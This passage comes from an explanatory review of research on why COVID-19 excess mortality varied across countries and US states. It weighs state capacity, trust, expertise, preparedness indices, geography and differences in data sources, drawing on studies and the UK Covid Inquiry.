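The same adjustment changed the result for the GHS Index. Before it, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths per head, but the correlation of +0.11 could easily be due to chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. High-scoring countries had older populations, which had hidden any advantage in the unadjusted figures.

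Using any of the other 21 countries in place of the United States made almost no difference. But all 22 are in Europe, North America or Northeast Asia. Ledesma and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If younger adults there are more vulnerable than Americans of the same age, American rates will understate expected deaths in young populations, and poor countries' ratios will be too high.

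The index has separate scores for government effectiveness and for two forms of institutional trust, so the study can also be used to compare capacity with trust. The last column shows how much the CMR changed with each extra 5 points out of 100, after adjustment for national income. The brackets give 95% intervals, widened to allow for the 57 measures tested.

| | Correlation with CMR | Change in CMR per 5 points |
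|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Trust in medical and health advice | −0.22 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.05) |

Government effectiveness explains 36% of the variation, public confidence 14% and trust in health advice 5%. National income does not seem to account for the first result, since the effect of government effectiveness was −0.21 both before and after adjusting for income. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, whose raters already knew how governments had coped, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

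This comparison favours capacity, but it is not quite fair to trust. Ledesma and colleagues tested each measure in a separate regression, and effective governments probably earn some of their citizens' confidence by being effective. If surveys measure trust less accurately than experts judge governments, trust will look less important than it is. The index also omits interpersonal trust, which was the best predictor of infections in the *Lancet* study.

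Ledesma and colleagues' results conflict with that study's null finding on government effectiveness. Their results also depend on which death estimates are used. With figures from the WHO or *The Economist*, only the index's risk category, which includes government effectiveness, still predicted fewer deaths.

Within the index, general features of the state and society predicted deaths better than most of the specialised measures. The overall risk category had a correlation of −0.59 with deaths, compared with −0.34 for the ability to respond quickly to an outbreak. Staff and beds in hospitals and clinics (−0.41) and access to communications (−0.40) were also fairly good predictors, while scores for laboratories and epidemiologists were weak predictors.

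### Weighing dozens of explanations together

Like the *Lancet* study, Ledesma and colleagues tested national characteristics one at a time, so they could not separate the effects of characteristics that overlap. Including dozens of them in a single regression does not work well either, because there are fewer than 200 countries. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025) used Bayesian model averaging to deal with this problem in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*.

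In this method, a model is a regression with a particular list of characteristics. Each of the 29 candidates can be included or left out, so there are 2²⁹ possible models, or about 537 million. The method gives each model a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible the researchers considered a model of its size beforehand. Brown and colleagues used a program to sample the models, then added up the probabilities of all those containing a given characteristic to get that characteristic's inclusion probability.

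Suppose only three models have any support. One contains age and the rule of law (probability 0.5), another contains age and control of corruption (0.3), and the last contains age alone (0.2). Age is in all three, so its inclusion probability is 1. The inclusion probability is 0.5 for the rule of law and 0.3 for control of corruption. If these two variables largely reflect the same thing, such as honest courts and police, its inclusion probability is divided between them, and each looks less important than the thing they share.

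Brown and colleagues applied the method to the WHO's estimates of 2020 excess mortality in 162 countries. They began with characteristics that change slowly or not at all and treated any inclusion probability above 0.21 as better than chance.

| Characteristic | Inclusion probability | Went with |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 0.97 | More deaths |
| Number of land borders | 0.79 | More deaths |
| Number of sea borders | 0.67 | Fewer deaths |
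| Rule of law | Just under 0.5 | Fewer deaths |
| Control of corruption | 0.45 | Fewer deaths |
| Regulatory quality | 0.39 | Fewer deaths |
| Government effectiveness | 0.27 | Fewer deaths |

A country that scores one standard deviation higher on the rule of law would be expected to have 0.24 fewer excess deaths per 1,000 people, or 2,400 fewer in a country of 10 million. When Brown and colleagues added faster-changing characteristics and each country's continent, the inclusion probability of the rule of law rose to almost 1 and its estimated effect more than doubled. The other measures of government lost most of their statistical support, probably because the analysis now attributed to the rule of law an effect it had previously divided among all the measures. The five most probable models all include the rule of law and explain nearly half of the variation in excess mortality.

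Government effectiveness, the usual measure of administrative capacity, predicted little better than chance. The study therefore supports the part of the argument about enforcing rules evenly more than the part about a competent civil service. But besides enforcement, the World Bank's rule of law index also reflects how far people have confidence in a society's rules and follow them, which comes close to institutional trust.

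Brown and colleagues list no survey measure of trust, either in other people or in institutions, among their candidate characteristics. Model averaging can attribute effects only to the characteristics it includes, so if trusting countries tend to have strong legal systems, it will attribute any effect of trust to the rule of law. The study therefore cannot show that institutions matter more than trust, though it is good evidence that the quality of institutions matters more than population density or hospital beds, which had little or no support.

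The GHS Index also had an inclusion probability of almost 1, but higher scores were associated with more deaths. In the most probable models, a score 10 points higher was associated with between 0.23 and 0.29 extra deaths per 1,000 people. Brown and colleagues doubt that preparation caused the extra deaths and suggest that the countries most at risk had prepared the most, but they did not test this. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO's estimates rely too much on officially reported deaths, which would make badly prepared countries look safer than they were.

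Brown and colleagues also tested whether countries with a strong rule of law did well because they chose better policies. They added school closures, stay-at-home orders, contact tracing and other policies as candidate predictors. If policy choice were the reason, these measures should have displaced the rule of law as a predictor, but they did not. School closures were associated with more deaths, presumably because countries in trouble were more likely to close their schools, and no other policy predicted deaths better than chance.

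Brown and colleagues conclude that how well governments carried out policies mattered more than which ones they chose. This agrees with Gisselquist and Vaccaro's findings, but it is an inference from a null result. Brown and colleagues averaged each policy over the year, so a government that acted in time to prevent a wave can look the same as one that acted after thousands had died.

### Fifty states under one constitution

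Countries differ in their laws, history, culture and how they record deaths, and no regression can adjust for all of these differences. Comparing parts of one country avoids many of them. The United States is a useful case because its state governments controlled much of the early response. The country had the highest GHS score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study had a lower CMR. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to states pursuing different strategies and to early federal rules that delayed testing.

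Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge (2024), in *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses*, compared the 50 states. They measured capacity by results that politicians of every party want, including low infant mortality, high literacy, little crime and sound public finances. They avoided using taxes or the number of public employees because a state may have a small government by choice. They then used factor analysis, which finds what several measures have in common, to give each state a single capacity score.

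States with more capacity had fewer excess deaths between April and December 2020. By 1 April 2021, they had also distributed more vaccine and fully vaccinated a larger share of their people. The vaccine result especially supports the case for capacity because many more people wanted a dose at that time than could get one. Vaccination numbers therefore depended mainly on how well states organised delivery, and much less on persuading the reluctant.

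These links remained after adjustment for age, race, wealth and several measures of partisanship. They also remained when Auerbach and colleagues included social capital, although states with more social capital also had fewer deaths. Having a Republican governor did not predict deaths or vaccination once the model included capacity.

Auerbach and colleagues next counted how many of five restrictions each state had imposed by July 2020: limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders, and closures of schools, restaurants and non-essential businesses. The number of restrictions alone did not predict deaths. In the most capable quarter of states, those with more restrictions had fewer deaths, while in the others restrictions made almost no difference. Among states with all five, the model predicts an 8% gap in excess deaths between the most capable quarter and the rest. Most of the effect came from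 stay-at-home orders, which are harder to enforce than school closures.

This is the most direct test of the claim that rules save lives only where a state can enforce them, but the evidence is weak. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. All but two states had at least three of the five restrictions, which leaves little variation. Auerbach and colleagues also did not observe enforcement itself, such as inspections or fines.

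One problem with the capacity score is that infant mortality and literacy depend on poverty, schooling and health over many years as well as on the state government. A healthier population would also be more likely to survive COVID-19. Auerbach and colleagues reply that such influences should not affect all their indicators, and that leaving out any one indicator hardly changes the scores. This addresses problems specific to one indicator, but long-standing social disadvantage could worsen nearly all of them.

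The examples they use to introduce their argument show how much capacity leaves unexplained. All four of these states had every one of the five restrictions:

| State | Capacity rank | Excess deaths (P-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 5 | 2.5% |
| West Virginia | 24 | 4.6% |
| New York | 26 | 13.1% |
| Mississippi | 50 | 13.8% |

Auerbach and colleagues pair Massachusetts with New York, and West Virginia with Mississippi, because the states in each pair have similar politics. In both pairs the more capable state had far fewer deaths. But West Virginia and New York have almost the same capacity, and New York's excess mortality was nearly three times West Virginia's. It was almost the same as that of Mississippi, the lowest-ranked state.

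## The case for expertise and preparation

A capable state can carry out a decision quickly, but somebody has to know what to decide. In January 2020 that meant judging from a few reports out of China that a new virus might spread around the world, and having some idea of how to stop it. People who stress expertise argue that a few places already had this knowledge and saved many lives by acting weeks before most others.

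Early action matters because infections multiply. Suppose infections double every week until a government acts, and then fall at a steady rate. Acting a week earlier halves both the peak and the total number of infections, and acting two weeks earlier cuts both to a quarter. In March 2020, infections in many countries were doubling in well under a week.

### Knowledge, advice and practice

"Expertise" covers three things. A country may have scientists who understand epidemics. Those scientists may have access to the people in charge, for example through a seat on an emergency committee. And officials may have practical know-how because they have run the response to an epidemic before and remember what went wrong.

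Expertise and preparation do not always go together. Ministers may consult excellent virologists too late, just as a government may employ people who understand AI but leave them out of decisions about it. An official who has organised a quarantine may know little virology but a lot about getting food to people who cannot leave home.

Scientific knowledge also crosses borders easily. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and laboratories anywhere could use it to design a test. A country with few virologists had access to it on the same day as a country with thousands. Experience of running a response is much harder to share, which is some reason to expect it to matter more than the number of scientists a country has.

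### Taiwan after SARS and South Korea after MERS

The best examples come from East Asia. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had all dealt with earlier coronaviruses. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, they used that experience to plan how to expand testing and tracing quickly, quarantine people and control their borders.

The respiratory disease SARS reached Taiwan in 2003 and spread through its hospitals. The authorities shut patients and staff inside one Taipei hospital. The following year the government opened the National Health Command Center to combine information from central and local authorities. Taiwan also revised its law on communicable diseases so that a single command centre could direct the work of different ministries in an epidemic.

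On 31 December 2019 Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. The government activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. A week later it linked immigration and health insurance records so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to an affected area. The vice-president at the time, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had become health minister during the SARS outbreak. Taiwan therefore combined scientific knowledge, access to power and practical experience, partly because Chen had all three.

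South Korea learned from its failure with MERS, another coronavirus disease. A traveller brought it home in May 2015, and it infected 186 people and killed 38. Most of those infected caught it in hospitals, which the government at first refused to name. Parliament changed the law that year to let investigators obtain phone location and card payment records, and to require officials to tell the public where infected people had been. In 2016 the government raised the head of the disease control agency to vice-minister rank and created a fast route for approving new tests in an emergency.

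South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and promised them quick approval, and on 4 February the government approved the first commercial test. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu later that month, laboratories could already test thousands of people a day.

These histories have an advantage over the regressions in earlier sections because we can trace each reform from the failure that prompted it to its use in 2020. The know-how involved was mainly about containment, which fits the *Lancet* study's finding that Taiwan did better at preventing infections than at keeping infected people alive.

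However, Taiwan and South Korea are famous because they did well, and a fair test has to include every place that had a similar warning. SARS also killed more than 40 people in Canada, which founded a national public health agency in 2004. During COVID-19, Canada had far fewer excess deaths per head than the United States or the United Kingdom, but far more than Australia or New Zealand, which SARS had barely touched. Earlier experience was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well.

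Most of the other places that SARS hit hard are in East or Southeast Asia, where people were already used to wearing masks. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Both also have effective governments, which could explain why they carried out reforms after one epidemic and why they did well in the next.

### Epidemiologists and laboratories in 183 countries

If scientific knowledge were decisive, countries with more trained epidemiologists and better laboratories should have had fewer deaths. Ledesma and colleagues tested this using the same age-adjusted death ratios that provided the strongest evidence for administrative capacity.

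| Measure | Correlation with deaths | Share of variation explained | Probability of a link this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | 1.2% | 15% |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 | 1.9% | 7% |
| Investigation of individual cases | −0.18 | 3.3% | 2% |
| Emergency plans | −0.27 | 7.3% | 0.03% |
| Exercises to practise the plans | −0.12 | 1.5% | 11% |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | 0.1% | 73% |
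| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | 36% | Under 0.01% |

Adjusting for national income slightly strengthens the evidence for expertise. Countries that scored higher on case investigation, laboratories' ability to detect priority diseases and the epidemiology workforce then had somewhat fewer deaths. Ledesma and colleagues report the first two links as significant. But chance would produce links as strong as these about 1% to 3% of the time, far above the 0.09% threshold they had set to allow for the number of tests. Like most of the index's results, these links also disappear when other teams' estimates of deaths are used.

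One possible defence is that the indicators are poor, since random error in a measure weakens its correlations. If a share *s* of the variation in an indicator is real and the rest is random error, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √*s*. For the epidemiology workforce to matter as much as government effectiveness appears to, 0.60 × √*s* would have to equal 0.11, which makes *s* about 3%. The indicator is probably more reliable than that.

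A more convincing defence is that the indicators measure the wrong thing. Ledesma and colleagues call the index an inventory of resources and plans, so it resembles the fire inspection described earlier. An accurate count of epidemiologists doesn't show whether any minister listens to them or whether they have ever worked in an epidemic. A good score for laboratories may reflect careful work on a few hundred samples a week, when COVID-19 required many thousands a day.

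The results for planning also suggest that the index largely measures expertise on paper. Having a written plan was a better predictor than having practised one, even though practice should be more useful. Perhaps well-run governments tend to write and publish plans, and the plans themselves did little. In that case, the correlation is evidence for the effect of administrative capacity rather than planning.

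### Good advice and late decisions in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom came second in the 2019 ranking and had many leading epidemiologists. Since July 2024, a public inquiry led by a former judge, Heather Hallett, has published reports on what went wrong.

The UK Covid Inquiry's first report found that the country had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. British planners had mainly expected influenza. A new influenza virus usually spreads too fast to contain, so a government expecting one focuses on treating the sick and has little reason to build a large test-and-trace system. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concluded that better processes might have prevented some of the human and financial losses from a pandemic that involved more than 235,000 deaths by the end of 2023.

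The plans may even have made matters worse, because a government with no plan might have been more worried. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes the slow start partly to misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared.

The second report covers political decisions in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers already knew the virus had spread beyond China and was causing more serious illness there than official figures showed. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. Yet they did not speed up their response or plan for a possible lockdown.

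Scientists did have a formal route to ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Hallett found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at great speed, but that the UK government did not give it clear objectives. This is a serious handicap, because epidemiologists can estimate how many people will die if schools stay open but cannot decide how many deaths would justify closing them. Ministers also kept saying they were "following the science". This gave the false impression that SAGE was making the decisions, and some of its members received abuse and threats.

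The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimates that England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown of 23 March had started a week earlier. That figure comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* records that the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented its modelling.

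The autumn of 2020 is better evidence that ignorance was not the main problem. By then scientists understood the virus much better, data and testing had improved, and advisers had long predicted a second wave. The governments still acted too late again, though Scotland was a partial exception. It responded quickly to local outbreaks, which Hallett credits with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales, which relaxed its restrictions too soon, had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations between August and December. The four governments had access to much the same science, though their populations and outbreaks differed.

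Testing shows the gap between knowledge and action most clearly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on testing, tracing and isolation in November. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, at about the time South Korean officials were meeting manufacturers. But nobody had coordinated the laboratories needed for large-scale testing, and by March the government had stopped widespread community testing. This failure to use expertise left policymakers with little idea how fast the virus was spreading and gave experts less information to work with.

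Vaccination went much better. The United Kingdom began the world's first COVID-19 vaccination programme in December 2020. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that the programme gave about 132 million doses in 2021.

### The Covid Crisis Group on the United States

The United States never held a comparable official inquiry. The closest equivalent is *Lessons from the Covid War*, a book by the Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts who had come together to prepare for a national commission that was never created. The group interviewed nearly 300 people and, according to American Scientist, concluded that the United States was unsurpassed in science and spending but had very poor results.

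Philip Zelikow, a historian who had directed the commission on the 11 September attacks, led the group. In *How America Lost the COVID-19 War*, Zelikow (2023) argues that American science was far more advanced than the country's ability to apply it. He thinks the poor response was mostly a cause of the country's political divisions, not a result of them as many people believe. In his account, officials lacked good information and practical tools, so they resorted to crude measures, which angered people and deepened the divisions.

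Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, was the group's one great policy success. Zelikow says that it owed little to scientific research and that Pfizer developed its vaccine without the programme's help. Officials succeeded by buying promising vaccines in advance and managing their manufacture and distribution. A supporter of administrative capacity could give the same account.

The group's conclusion deserves some caution because its members included prominent specialists, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, and experts may find it easier to conclude that governments wasted good science than that the science was wrong. The group also studied one country in depth, so it could not show that better-organised governments made more use of the same knowledge.

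Zelikow is pessimistic about learning from crises. Americans largely forgot the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, and in April 2023 Zelikow judged the country no better prepared than it had been in early 2020. The United States lost more than a million people to COVID-19 without major reform, which makes Taiwan and South Korea, which reformed after earlier epidemics, look less typical. Those epidemics were frightening enough to discredit existing arrangements but small enough for governments to see what had gone wrong and fix it. That may have made reform easier, though two cases are too few to establish this.

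### Did the experts agree too soon?

Hallett and Zelikow both assume that experts broadly knew what to do and that governments failed to do it. The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee dispute this in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They think experts settled too quickly on measures with little evidence behind them and then treated doubters as enemies.

Macedo and Lee explain their reasoning in the Undark interview *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025). Before 2020, public health researchers doubted that school closures and similar measures would do much against a respiratory virus. A 2019 WHO report called the evidence poor and advised against contact tracing, quarantine for exposed people and border closures in any circumstances. Early in 2020, a WHO mission spent about a week in China and endorsed the Chinese strategy for the whole world. Italy adopted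 it, and many other countries followed. Macedo and Lee say the evidence had not changed enough to justify this reversal. In PBS's *Authors of 'In Covid's Wake' on their criticism*, Macedo adds that older plans had warned that officials would be tempted to use strict measures to appear in control.

This history shows that experts do not always agree, but it does not show that the earlier view was right. The 2019 report was about influenza, and a government that followed it would have rejected the contact tracing and quarantine that Taiwan and South Korea relied on. Earlier American plans were not all sceptical of such measures either. *Reflections and Revisionism*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that President George W. Bush's administration had planned to use them.

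Macedo and Lee also compare the 50 American states and find that stricter policies were not associated with fewer deaths before vaccines arrived. Lee says the measures may have worked, but that the data do not show a systematic benefit. Macedo accepts that there is some evidence of an effect on infections. Auerbach and colleagues similarly found that the number of restrictions in a state did not predict deaths. Like the policy results of Brown and colleagues, both comparisons can miss a real benefit if states imposed restrictions only once they were in trouble.

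A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics Policy and Public Health* calls Macedo and Lee's statistical analysis too simple. It says that international research shows control policies reduced transmission, and that the United States could have avoided 300,000 deaths before vaccines became widely available. But it credits choices "generally short of lockdowns", so it may not contradict Macedo and Lee on lockdowns themselves. The UK Inquiry disagrees with the critics more directly, rejecting the claim that Britain was wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. By then, it says, the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life, though earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary.

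The charge that experts overstepped does not depend on whether restrictions worked. Newspapers asked epidemiologists whether they would go to a sports event or a religious service, and presented the answers as a guide for everyone. Lee objects that people whose job is to stop disease will give infection more weight than others do, and that well-paid professionals could stay home more easily than most. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people will catch the virus at a church service, but has no special knowledge of how much the service matters to those who attend.

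*Reflections and Revisionism* concedes that some of these criticisms are fair. Experts were slow to recognise that the virus spread through the air, and senior officials at first discouraged masks. The review also criticises two leading government scientists, Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, for trying to suppress debate about the Great Barrington Declaration. The declaration, published in October 2020, called for ending general restrictions and for "focused protection" of vulnerable people. But it did not explain how to protect them in a country where, by one estimate, more than 176 million people had a condition that put them at high risk.

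The review's main complaint is that Macedo and Lee overstate how much power experts had. Governors, Congress and business lobbies made or shaped the decisions. Nevada reopened its casinos while it still restricted worship, and many states reopened bars before schools, which many public health experts opposed. If experts had been in charge, those states would probably have done the reverse. The biologist Joshua Weitz worries instead, in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, that accounts which play down the pandemic's severity help people who want to dismantle public health institutions. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether Macedo and Lee are right about the evidence.

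The two sides come closest on schools. The critics are more persuasive there than on lockdowns, according to the Princeton letter, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four British governments had properly examined what closures would do to children's education and health. SAGE could not have settled that question with epidemiology alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Inquiry now wants SAGE to recruit experts openly and draw on a wider range of people.

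## The case that national traits explain little

Taiwan had experience of SARS and an effective government, but it is also an island. Sceptics argue that geography did more to protect places like Taiwan from Covid-19 than their politics or society, and that population age, wealth and the date the virus arrived account for much of the remaining difference between countries. They also think the reported links between deaths and trust, capacity or expertise are fragile, because they appear or disappear with small changes in data and method.

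Few researchers defend as a whole the view that national traits explain little. The evidence for it is scattered across studies by researchers who were mostly trying to show something else, and some of these researchers are convinced that preparation saves lives.

### Islands and their borders

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise a study they published in *BMJ Open* in December 2025, which compared age-standardised excess mortality in 47 islands and 142 other countries for 2020 and 2021. Any country surrounded by water counted as an island, including the United Kingdom and Singapore. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the other countries averaged 193.

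Among non-island countries, those with higher scores on the 2019 GHS Index had fewer excess deaths, even after adjustment for income and corruption. A score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. The score did not predict excess deaths among islands. Boyd, Baker and Wilson think this is because islands could keep the virus out, which made their internal defences less important. Some islands with weak health services kept cases low by closing their borders for a long time. Including islands in the same regression as other countries can hide a benefit of preparation in those other countries, which may be one reason the index looked useless in early studies.

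The figure of 26.7 applies to a country that would otherwise have had 100 excess deaths per 100,000. The researchers analysed the cube root of each country's excess mortality rate to reduce the influence of a few countries with extremely high rates. The cube root of 100 is 4.642. Ten extra points on the index lower it to about 4.185, and cubing that gives 73.3. By the same arithmetic, ten points would mean about 57 fewer deaths per 100,000 in a country that would otherwise have had 300, but only 8 or 9 fewer in one that would have had 20.

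Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at borders in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which had openly tried to eliminate the virus, averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal. The other 188 countries averaged 166.5 more. Only seven countries in the study, six islands and Mongolia, had fewer deaths than normal.

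Islands that banned all foreign arrivals for longer tended to have fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.62. Among other countries the correlation was only −0.13, which could easily be due to chance. But the nine islands that never imposed a total ban had the lowest average, at 27.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Some of them, such as Barbados, quarantined arriving travellers instead. Islands could therefore use their geographic advantage without a total ban.

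National traits may also have affected how well islands used that advantage. Boyd and colleagues had corruption data for 19 of the islands. When they added corruption to the regression, the estimated benefit of a longer border closure halved and was no longer statistically significant. Less corrupt governments may have run their borders better or had fewer deaths for other reasons, but 19 islands are too few to tell.

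### Democracy and inequality

*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a follow-up by Boyd, reports that democracy was associated with fewer deaths on islands, while low inequality mattered more elsewhere. Boyd suggests that strict borders depend on public consent, and that more equal societies can more easily act together and protect vulnerable people.

The supplement to *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, the preprint behind these claims, gives the regressions. Outside the islands, democracies had fewer excess deaths, but the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for income, population and GHS score. The link remained on the 29 islands with enough data. A difference this large between islands and other countries would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, and it persisted when the researchers left out any one of the 163 countries.

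The result for inequality is weaker. Among the 99 non-islands, more equal countries had fewer deaths after similar adjustments. But only 18 islands had enough data, and the link between inequality and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the data do not show that inequality mattered more off islands than on them.

Other researchers have found broader effects. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality* reports that, in a sample of 78 countries, the more democratic ones had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age, wealth and health coverage. *Does economic inequality really worsen pandemics*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, criticizes a different study for relying on a simple cross-country regression. Cato has long disputed the harms of inequality, but its objection to the method applies equally to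 most research on trust and state capacity.

### Region, wealth and timing

Boyd and colleagues report average excess mortality of 28 per 100,000 in high-income countries, 46 in Southeast Asia, East Asia and Oceania, and 312 in sub-Saharan Africa. Their averages and spreads for seven groups of countries, including these three, imply that a country's group alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in excess mortality. Ledesma and colleagues, who measured deaths differently, found that government effectiveness explained 36% of the variation. Part of the 45% reflects wealth, since one of the groups consists of rich countries from several continents.

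Jang and colleagues tested the role of wealth in 59 countries with complete monthly death records. The link between high GHS scores and low excess mortality weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The two groups hardly overlapped on the index's risk category, which covers governance, so a country with a good score there was usually a rich one. Advanced economies averaged 76 points and emerging ones 60, and most countries were within about 7 points of their group's average.

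From 2022 on, the link was weak even across all 59 countries. By then excess mortality had fallen far almost everywhere, which left less variation to explain. Jang and colleagues also estimated normal deaths by extending the 2015–2019 trend, and that kind of forecast becomes less reliable each year.

Their results only partly support the sceptics. In a regression for 2021, countries with better scores for risk and early detection still had fewer excess deaths after controlling for the index's other four categories and whether each economy was advanced or emerging. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index mainly reflects the general strength of a country's institutions and economy. That conclusion undermines the index as a measure of preparation, but it is much less damaging to the case that administrative capacity matters.

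Adjusting for wealth is also difficult. An extra $5,000 a head would transform a poor country but barely change a rich one, so a regression that treats every dollar alike adjusts badly. Boyd, Baker and Wilson cite a 2024 critique by Bollyky and others, which argued that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income. They used the logarithm of income, which compares countries by percentage differences. After this adjustment, GHS scores were still linked to deaths in non-island countries.

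The results also depend on when researchers stop counting deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more reported COVID-19 deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). This correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which covered deaths worldwide up to July 2020, also found more deaths in countries with higher scores (0.31). One plausible reason is that early deaths depended heavily on where travellers happened to take the virus first, and rich, well-connected countries received many travellers.

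Timing affects results for trust as well. Casey analysed reported deaths in 35 mainly advanced countries separately for the periods before and after mid-November 2020. In the first period, countries with more trust in government and less wealth inequality had fewer deaths, while the result for interpersonal trust was not statistically significant. In the second, interpersonal trust became significant and inequality no longer mattered.

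Countries that delayed the virus also benefited from the delay. New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality did not rise above zero until April 2023, long after vaccines had become available. A country that the virus reached late by luck would have benefited in the same way.

### The same regression with other death estimates

Ledesma and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for both preparation and administrative capacity, using excess deaths estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. After adjustment for income, a country's age-adjusted death ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra 5 points on the GHS Index. When they repeated the analysis with other estimates, the change was +0.07 using the WHO's and +0.01 using *The Economist*'s, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

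The estimates differ most for the lowest-scoring countries. For those scoring below 40, the institute's figure was generally two to three times the WHO's. Suppose a country that scores 60 had 150 excess deaths per 100,000 on every estimate, and one that scores 30 had 100 on one estimate and 250 on another. The better-prepared country did worse on the first estimate and better on the second.

Ledesma and colleagues defend the institute's figures because they distrust estimates that rely on official reports. They cite a postmortem survey in Zambia that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Knutsen and Kolvani, political scientists at the University of Oslo, argue that democracy and state capacity affect how honestly governments report deaths. If they are right, estimates that rely on those reports will understate deaths in autocratic states as well as weak ones.

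But the institute's figures are also open to doubt, because all three teams had to rely on statistical models for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa. If a model assumes that countries with poor health services have more deaths, a researcher who compares its estimates with preparedness scores may only be rediscovering that assumption. The same doubt applies to the results of Boyd, Baker and Wilson, who used later estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which the same institute coordinates. The models may also account for part of the large differences between regions.

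Jang and colleagues' sample avoids this difficulty because it includes only countries with complete death records. It also leaves out most poor countries, where differences in state capacity may matter most.

### Why correlated traits are hard to separate

The sceptics' other statistical problem is that trust, income and good government tend to occur together, so few countries show the effect of one without the others. Better death records would not solve this. In an invented set of 150 countries, half have high trust and half have good government. The percentages are average excess deaths (P-scores).

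| | Good government | Poor government |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 66 countries, 5% | 9 countries, 9.5% |
| Low trust | 9 countries, 10.5% | 66 countries, 15% |

Countries with both high trust and good government have excess mortality 10 points lower than countries with neither. Dividing those 10 points between trust and government depends on the 18 countries that have only one of the two, because the other 132 have both or neither. Excess mortality is 5.5 points lower in countries with only high trust than in those with neither, and 4.5 points lower in countries with only good government, so trust looks slightly more important.

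Now suppose that one research team estimates excess mortality at 9% in one of the nine countries with high trust and poor government, and another team estimates it at 27%. Real estimates can differ threefold like this. Using the higher estimate raises the group's average by 2 points, to 11.5%. A regression on all 150 countries would then attribute 5.5 points to good government and 4.5 to trust, so changing the estimate for one country would reverse their order.

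The correlation between trust and good government in this example is 0.76. Correlations in real data are similar. *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional* reports a correlation of 0.73 between low corruption and income, and 0.80 between low corruption and democracy. The researchers left corruption out of their main regressions on democracy, partly because the two were so closely related and partly because they think democracy works by reducing corruption. The choice is reasonable, but it means their estimate for democracy may include some of the effect of honest government.

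Adding income as a third correlated trait makes this harder, because a researcher then also needs countries whose income is higher or lower than their trust and quality of government would predict. Any study of trust will probably cover fewer than 150 countries, because many have no survey data.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in several of these respects at once.

| Study | Outcome | Source of figures | How it tested traits | Main result |
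|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | Infections and fatality ratio | Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | One at a time | Both kinds of trust went with fewer infections |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | The same institute | One at a time, with income | Effective government and preparation went with fewer deaths |
| Brown and colleagues | Excess deaths | WHO | 29 together, without trust surveys | Rule of law went with fewer deaths, preparation with more |
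| Casey | Reported deaths | Official reports | Four together | Both kinds of trust went with fewer deaths |
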